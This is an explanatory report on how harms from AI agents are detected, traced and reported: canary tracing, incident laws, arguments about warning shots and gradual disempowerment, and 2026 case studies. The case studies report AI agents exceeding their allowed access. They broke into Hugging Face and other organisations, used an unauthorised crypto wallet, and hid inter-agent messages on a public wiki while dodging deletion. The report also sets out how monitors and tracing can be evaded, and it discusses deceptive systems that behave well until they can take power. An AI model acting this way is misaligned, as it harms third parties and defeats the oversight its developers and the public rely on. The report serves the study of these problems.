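Companies may delete this evidence before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. In the earlier example, identifying the sender of the invoices took 60 days, so under a 30-day rule the log of the first batch would have been deleted a month earlier. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and keep logs longer for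 agents that do risky work, such as helping people make financial decisions. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so a full investigation of their agents may be impossible.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report about an agent must contain. Their list includes all messages between the agent and its user, everything the agent read or changed, its reasoning, the tools it called and the results they returned, the identity and permissions it used, and any communication with other agents. They were mainly concerned with attackers taking control of agents, but think much of the list could also apply when the agent itself causes the harm.

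An agent chooses its steps while it runs, so its design doesn't show what it did. Several items on the list therefore come in pairs. A report should give the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, as well as the freedom its makers allowed it and the freedom it exercised. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters whether a person approved the code or the agent published it by itself. The report should also trace the chain of delegation back to whoever set the task. This may be the most valuable item for a victim, because it leads to a person or company that a court can hold responsible.

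### Tracing an agent that carries no label

These records are of little use to a victim who doesn't know which company holds them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The victim sees what the agent did but not the account behind it. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, has logs tied to accounts but no efficient way to find the right one among a great many sessions. Investigators can link the agent's actions to an account by hand, as they did after the intrusion into Hugging Face, but organisations have to arrange their cooperation separately for each case.

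They propose feeding the agent something distinctive, which they call a canary, and then looking for it in the vendor's logs. In the invoice case, the steps would be as follows.

1. Recipients report the invoices to a body with the authority to make tracing requests, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team.
2. That body replies to an invoice and includes an invented reference code that appears nowhere else. When the agent reads the reply, it passes the text to the model, and the code enters the vendor's log.
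3. The body notes the time and asks each participating vendor to search for the code in a short period around it.
4. The vendor whose log contains the code identifies the account. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the result to the authorities for a legal investigation.

In the tests, exact codes worked almost perfectly when they reached the model unaltered. Ordinary software sometimes removed or changed them, for instance by summarising a web page. A dishonest deployer could also rewrite every incoming message. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the content, for example in a combination of topic, tone and writing habits. The tests in the table used five such properties per session and counted a match when the vendor's software found at least four, or at least three for conversations.

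| | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a small error rate in the last column produces many false matches when the search covers many conversations. If a vendor had 100,000 conversations in the period searched, a 1.5 per cent error rate would produce 1,500 false matches alongside the right one. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, or about 200 false matches, but the search then finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The result is therefore a list of suspects to investigate, not proof against any of them. An exact code largely avoids this problem because a random string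 is very unlikely to occur twice.

A deployer who knew the method but not the chosen properties could evade the search by discarding every conversation that looked as if it might be marked, but in the tests this also discarded 84 per cent of the unmarked conversations.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated conversations, archived web pages and practice hacking targets, not in a vendor's live service. The method works only if the agent is still reading new material, so it would not help with an agent that sent its invoices and never opened the replies. The vendor must keep logs and search them honestly, which is an awkward condition when the agent is the vendor's own. The method does not cover agents whose models run entirely on the deployer's own computers.

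### What companies must report at the end of 2026

Several laws require, or will soon require, AI companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, sets out how to do this. A draft of the code committed signatories to report the chain of events behind an incident and to analyse its root cause. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use.

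Article 73 of the same Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, or to the AI Office if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before then. The postponed requirements include keeping logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period could end before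 anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a stranger's server and injured no one would count only if it met the conditions on catastrophic risk or deception.

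New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The deadline shortens the delay between detection and reporting but doesn't limit how long detection takes, so a developer that fails to notice an incident for six months would not be late.

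Outsiders have few ways to check. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York nor California requires third-party audits. In January 2026, before the final amendment, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* described fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but no right for individuals to sue under the Act.

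Under all four sets of rules, the report goes to a government body, so victims and journalists learn from it only what that body publishes or passes on. The laws also concentrate on severe harm, so the false invoices would probably trigger none of these duties, however many people paid. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the people who run AI systems may be unable to detect harm with diffuse effects, which would leave detection entirely to those affected. They cite a study of faults in cloud services that run generative AI, where humans rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents even though companies watch these services closely. Nobody has settled whether harm from one model to many people is one incident or many. If the losses were counted separately, a thousand $12 losses would each fall below any sensible threshold.

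### Cost, secrecy and people who will not comply

Recording everything an agent reads and does takes storage, and someone has to interpret the records. Chan and colleagues would therefore match record-keeping to the risk, for example by starting with larger businesses or with tools that handle dangerous pathogens. This would control costs, but it might exempt an agent that sends invoices for a small company, and agents that seem too minor to log can easily cause diffuse harm.

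Privacy is harder to protect. If an agent handles someone's shopping, correspondence and banking, its log records much of that person's life. Governments or companies could misuse such records. Chan and colleagues accept that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few companies. They note that real-time monitoring can work without storing anything, and propose that investigators see identifiable records only when they can show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator agrees. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues keeps the search inside the vendor, so the requesting body does not see unrelated conversations.

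Companies also fear that reports will expose trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might compromise a system to force its owner to disclose confidential details in the report. Fear of exposure can lead to under-reporting, which they say has happened under the Biological Weapons Convention. They suggest that companies preserve more evidence than they publish, and that public reports use broad categories instead of narrative. They point to European aviation, where some events must be reported, but the rules require identifying details to be removed and protect people who report from punishment. This system helps an industry learn from its mistakes, but it is less useful to a victim who wants to sue, because the removed details may include the name of whoever was responsible.

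Fraudsters will not label their agents, and an attacker may alter an agent's logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and websites could refuse requests from unlabelled agents, though an agent might get round this by using a website as a human would. The objection is weaker for accidental harm, because a deployer like the directory company, which doesn't know that its agent is misbehaving, has no reason to remove an identifier or filter incoming messages for canaries.

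Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. If a hosting company runs the model, its logs can still help trace the agent. If the deployer runs the model on rented computers, Chan and colleagues suggest that the provider could look for very large deployments and ask for proof that identifiers or logs are in place. They also warn that a few companies dominate this market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. A small deployer running a downloaded model on its own machine would escape these checks, unless the banks, email providers and websites its agent uses insist on knowing whose agent it is.

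## The case that correction fails for the gravest harms

Identifiers and logs help people correct a harm after it has happened, so they are useful only if people survive the harm, recognise it and still have the power to respond. Some AI researchers and campaigners think the gravest harms would leave at least one of these conditions unmet. They can accept relying on complaints and lawsuits to deal with false invoices, but not to deal with a disaster that kills most people or permanently takes away their power.

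There are three separate arguments that ordinary social feedback fails to correct the gravest harms. The first is that an irreversible disaster leaves nobody able to learn from it. The second is that people could lose influence so slowly, and in such prosperous times, that they never see a harm to correct. The third is that people respond badly even when warned.

### Disasters that nobody can learn from

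A warning shot is a harm small enough to survive and clear enough to make people act before a larger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a superintelligence would provide one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down in time.

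Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Either way, the disaster would become a reason to develop AI faster.

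Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why a dangerous system might show no signs of danger. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends would perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. It would behave like a safe system until its incentives changed, which would happen only once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

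Whether good behaviour is reassuring depends on how often a dangerous system would slip up:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × P(clean record | dangerous) / P(clean record | safe)

If a dangerous system never slips, it is as likely as a safe one to produce a clean record, so even a very long clean record is no evidence of safety. If it has a 1 per cent chance of slipping visibly on each task, while a safe system never slips, its chance of completing 500 tasks without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A clean record of that length would cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 150. The argument from irreversibility therefore needs a sharp change in behaviour at some level of ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate by saying that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Systems below that level would have to fail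 visibly but be unable to do permanent damage, while systems above it would have to be able to do permanent damage without failing visibly first.

The best reply is that AI abilities develop unevenly, so harms should come in a range of sizes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were skilled enough to break into another company but, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, bad at hiding their traces. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the year's incidents at Level 2 on its scale. Even Christiano expects some large failures along the way, such as an automated company that runs off with the money.

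When harms range from minor to severe, a catastrophe is less likely to come without any warning, but the warnings may not reach the public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observes that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt third parties than incidents contained within their own systems. The Center for a New American Security cites him in a July 2026 commentary and concludes that outsiders may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

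Christiano raises the possibility that people who are good at fixing small failures will never see a medium-sized one. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which small harms lead to general corrections. Developers could patch each fault quickly enough to prevent a public outcry without removing the underlying cause. Ordinary feedback would then seem to be working well until a failure occurred that was too large to correct.

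Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn much from the failures they do see. When a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to identify the probable cause. Worn wiring ran near a leaking coolant line in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven spacecraft NASA later sent to land on the moon did so. AI developers cannot trace faults like this, because training produces models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Instead, they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

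People can stop a harm without understanding it, as when a hospital switches off an agent that endangers patients. But switching off one agent gives little assurance that the next model will be safe, which matters if the next failure could be irreversible.

### Losing influence while the figures look good

People could also lose control without any AI system attacking them or even misbehaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

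If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to faster and cheaper rivals, and workers lose the income that made companies cater to them. Governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil-funded states, which need less from their citizens and have less reason to give them a say.

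These changes would also weaken people's means of objecting. Customers with little money cannot hurt a company much by leaving. Strikes have no force against an employer that doesn't need the strikers. People would struggle to bring lawsuits if AI systems wrote and interpreted laws too complex for them to follow. A government with automated police could predict protests and stop them early. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

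Using one institution to repair another may not help. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

People might not notice much of this, because the usual measures of success could all be improving. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which GDP grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve while people have less and less say in what happens. Christiano argues that such figures could mislead, because it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and AI will make organisations much better at meeting any target they can measure. A police force that wants fewer complaints could eventually get them by hiding its failures and putting pressure on people who complain. For a while people would spot such tricks and choose better measures, but in time the system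 would become too complex for people to keep up with. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong.

This directly challenges relying on social feedback to detect harm, because complaints would also fall if correction were working. The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all their economic and political roles, and on people failing to organise against this while institutions still need them.

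In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the premise about organising. Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and omits those that would slow the process. People who lose work or autonomy discuss their losses, find someone to blame and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

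Jedlička makes a strong case that people would resist losing their influence, but doesn't show that they would succeed. The paper acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and it predicts serious social conflict, which is far from orderly correction. Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the point about national differences, arguing that countries that give up AI's economic benefits to protect human influence could end up weaker than those that don't. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Much therefore depends on whether people object early, when the economic figures may give them little reason to.

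Another reply is that a slow decline would be unstable. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, whereas people who could no longer do so would soon lose control altogether. Christiano had said earlier in the discussion that most ways of falsifying what people see would leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise, at least until quite late. Although his story describes how correction could fail, he had also said that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

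### Why a warning may change nothing

Even a survivable, visible disaster may change nothing. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, criticises colleagues who hope a small disaster will persuade people they are right. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. Reports emerge one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

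Nobody could overlook the deaths in this example, but tracing their cause takes so long that the public never connects them with AI. Elmore concludes that a warning works only if it confirms something that people already know would mean AI is dangerous, if they recognise it quickly, and if it suggests what to do next. Most of the preparation therefore has to happen before the event.

Near misses are especially easy to dismiss. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. *The Lemoine Effect*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes how repeated alarms can make this worse. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming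 that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to make the concern reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as a precedent. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. In August 2025 such research continued with few limits worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The uncertainty about the virus's origin weakens the comparison, because governments might respond better to an AI accident with a clear record of what the agent did.

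A simple calculation shows how much depends on the response. Suppose that warning shots and catastrophes happen independently and at constant rates, with w warning shots for every catastrophe on average, and that each warning has a chance e of prompting effective action. The chance that an effective warning comes before the first catastrophe is

we / (we + 1)

| Warnings per catastrophe (w) | Chance each one works (e) | Chance of an effective warning in time |
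|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why graded harms are not enough on their own. Ten warnings that people mostly ignore are no better than one they always act on. The constant rates are also a simplification, since catastrophes may become more likely as AI improves.

Governments may also understand a warning and still refuse to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone. In a simplified version, winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth nothing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster that wipes out the prize and costs each country D. The winner expects 90 − 0.1D and the loser expects −0.1D. Winning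 is better by 90 however large D is, so a warning that makes both countries expect a worse disaster gives neither a reason to stop. If a country believes its own AI carries only a 5 per cent risk, the advantage of winning becomes 95 + 0.05D, so expecting a worse disaster gives it more reason to race.

The calculation changes if the countries can make an enforceable agreement to stop. Each expects 45 − 0.1D if both race with equal chances of winning, and zero if both stop, so both should prefer to stop once D exceeds 450. *Strategic Preemption* allows that a severe enough warning could work by leading governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that rising concern about uncontrolled AI is making cooperation more feasible. It notes that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the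 risks of advanced AI, and that eleven countries and the European Union later agreed to link their AI safety institutes. These steps show that governments respond to concern, but neither limits what a developer may build.

The best general reply to this pessimism is that people do react to vivid events. The forum post *preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are often reactive by design, so proposals that look impossible today may be open to discussion after a concrete incident. Stefan Torges makes a similar point in a comment on Elmore's essay, citing political science research suggesting that policy often changes in bursts after a shock. He adds that ChatGPT's release set off a flurry of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

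A vivid event can alarm people without making them more cautious. Americans had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances, according to *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, but the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, alarmed them and brought a surge of public money for research. They responded by speeding up, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same response to an AI disaster.

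Recent experience also counts against the strongest version of the Lemoine effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary from August 2026, criticizes Washington for doing little after hackers used AI to do most of the work in attacks on nine Mexican government agencies. But the later Hugging Face intrusion drew a strong political reaction, so people could still be alarmed after repeated false starts. The commentary suggests that the intrusion got attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. If so, the public's response to a warning depends partly on how a developer chooses to present it.

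### Evidence that would count against the position

A year without visible incidents cannot settle the argument that correction fails for irreversible disasters, because it could occur whether a system is safe or is dangerous and hiding its intentions. Visible failures are more informative. The argument would be weaker if more capable agents kept making mistakes that outsiders could see, and if investigators could explain those mistakes well enough to prevent them in later models. It would be stronger if investigators found in old logs that agents had concealed serious misbehaviour for months, or if the same fault kept returning after developers said they had fixed it.

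Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure the slow loss of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. While people still do most of the work, steady figures are weak evidence against the argument that correction fails. The argument can be tested properly only when AI does much more of the work. It would be seriously weakened if voters could still force through policies that AI companies opposed, or if a country withdrew AI from some public function after complaints without falling behind its rivals.

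The claim that people fail to act on warnings is the easiest to test, because governments have already had several. A near miss that led to lasting limits on the activity that caused it would be strong evidence against the claim. Hearings and letters would be weak evidence, since they take little effort and may change nothing. If governments responded mainly by funding faster development, or let new rules lapse once press coverage faded, Elmore's pessimism would look justified.

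## Who noticed the AI agent incidents of 2026

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence on whether people notice what agents do to them. In most of the known cases, OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing a model when the model acted on the systems of uninvolved third parties. The developer was therefore also the deployer, and there were no customers to complain or leave.

Each detection lag in the table ends when someone discovered the act, even if its source was still unknown. All dates are in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure page may include cases that also appear in other rows, so the rows can't be added together.

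| Case | Date of the act | Did the victim notice? | Who identified the source | Detection lag | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Yes, but not whose agents they were | OpenAI, 20 July | About 2 days | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| DseWiki, a German website | From 24 May | Yes, as spam | Outside researchers, late August | 9 days as spam, about 3 months as AI agents | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
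| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | No, the tip was in the spam | Anthropic | About 10 weeks | Anthropic and the police, 9 October |
| 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Apparently not | Anthropic, late September | Up to 5 months | Axios, 9 October |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | From April | No, in the two that Anthropic could reach | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | Anthropic, 30 July |
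| A fourth Anthropic case | January | Unclear | Anthropic, August | About 7 months | Anthropic, September |
| 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page | January to 6 October, mostly May and June | Mostly unclear | OpenAI | Often 2 months or more | OpenAI, from 16 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | By September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | News of a government review, 26 September |

### The intrusion that its victim caught

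Agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 July. The company's monitoring connected several warning signs, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell which model had produced them, or whether that model was commercial or one that anybody can download. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

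OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source in a statement on 21 July. According to its technical report, its staff had detected suspicious activity on the company's network on 19 July. They contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials and then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face's article had been public for three days when OpenAI's staff detected the activity, so it may have helped them make the connection.

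Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect the harm, then waited another week to learn who had caused it. People who want more disclosure would expect this pattern. An identifier on the agents' requests could have eliminated most of the week's wait, if the agents had kept it.

OpenAI had also missed several chances to act before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable. Staff took the service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI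 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's early failure was at the third of the four stages set out at the start of this report. People who could have stopped the agents had noticed and traced the activity, then judged it tolerable. Better detection would not have changed that judgement. An outsider might have judged differently, but no outsider knew about the activity.

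Smaller victims of the same agents seem to have depended on OpenAI to tell them. On 28 July the company reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The technical report also describes agents using Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the site on 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention it. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion within two days but may have missed this smaller attack seven weeks earlier.

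Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped, with a security team, automatic monitoring and AI tools for sorting through alerts. A volunteer who runs a website in the evenings has nothing comparable. Even so, the weekend seems to have slowed Hugging Face down, since it afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### A moderator who saw spam

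DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May and used the site to share answers to research questions OpenAI had set them. According to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

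Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. By 19 June the agents had noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

By the definition used here, the victim detected this harm in nine days. But the moderator seems to have taken it for ordinary spam, which nobody would report as an AI incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were a visible but weak clue, because anybody can choose a username, and a moderator in June had no public example of agents behaving like this.

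Four researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective made the connection. After the Hugging Face attack, they began looking for traces of other AI agents on the internet. They worked out what kinds of old website an agent might be able to write on, searched those sites, and rebuilt DseWiki's deleted pages from its edit history. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the agents first posted on DseWiki.

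The moderator, and probably OpenAI, noticed the activity before late August, when The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims it was first noticed. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses opened the wiki, and they infer that employees found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI ended most of the harm within a month but said nothing publicly in the 74 days before somebody else disclosed it.

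OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Reuters' sources said that company officials had known for weeks and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published its report, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

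Other ways of getting the information had already failed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Lupia and McCubbins saw this difficulty in asking the organisation being overseen for information. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Even if OpenAI met its legal deadline, the public learned nothing from the report. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, told Reuters five days after the story broke that OpenAI had not contacted him.

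### Harms found only in the developers' records

On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

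Another Anthropic model sent visa applications to the US State Department through its public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department's account does not suggest that its staff had noticed the applications or wondered where they came from.

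Ordinary precautions limited the harm in both cases. No detective spent time on the false tip, and nobody received a visa. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count this as resilience, since both organisations already had ways of dealing with bad submissions. But when a spam filter discards a message, the sender learns nothing and the people who run the filter have no reason to ask who sent it, so the fault that produced the message remains. If a more convincing false tip had got past the filter, it would have reached investigators who had no idea that an AI agent might have written it.

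Anthropic found its more serious cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic identified all three cases within a day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One intrusion had exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data.

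An outsider's automatic defences caught part of one of these incidents. A model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used stolen credentials to get further into one company's systems. PyPI's defences limited the damage, much as the police site's spam filter did, but they didn't identify the source, which remained unknown until Anthropic looked.

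In August, while preparing material for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. They contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, after an initial scan, selected 9.2 million for closer examination. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The figures show why spot checks could easily have missed these cases. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Until then Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the event, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a company checks a random share s of its runs, the chance that its sample contains at least one of six bad ones is

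1 − (1 − s)⁶

Checking 1 per cent of runs gives a 6 per cent chance, and checking 10 per cent gives 47 per cent. The shares are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that a reviewer recognises a bad run on sight. Anthropic found that one of its newer automatic monitors would have missed the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

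OpenAI's records contain a similar backlog. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, along with its first six reports. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. For example, on 26 June a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

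In another of these cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The website's operators may know what happened, but OpenAI did not name the site, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they had noticed.

*Australia's Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* (Sandle, 2026) reports that the Australian government began an urgent review after an OpenAI agent accessed a non-public portal for health statistics. The review alone doesn't show whether officials noticed the access themselves or learned of it from OpenAI. The case shows that the government responded once it knew, but it shouldn't count as evidence for or against victims' ability to notice harm.

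### How one discovery led to others

Ordinary correction has a poor record when measured by the number of victims who noticed. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have recognised an AI agent at work. The moderator took the activity for spam, and the police and two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing until the developer told them. Most of these victims suffered little harm, which partly excuses their silence, but a company would normally want to know that an intruder had opened its database.

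The tally leaves out what happened after Hugging Face published its account. OpenAI traced the attack to itself within five days. OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its own records, and Meta also disclosed that a model had broken into a real system during testing. The attack gave the Nightingale researchers the idea to look for other agents, and their report prompted a volunteer search. In about three months, one company's discovery had led to the disclosure of more than twenty incidents, most of which had happened before the attack.

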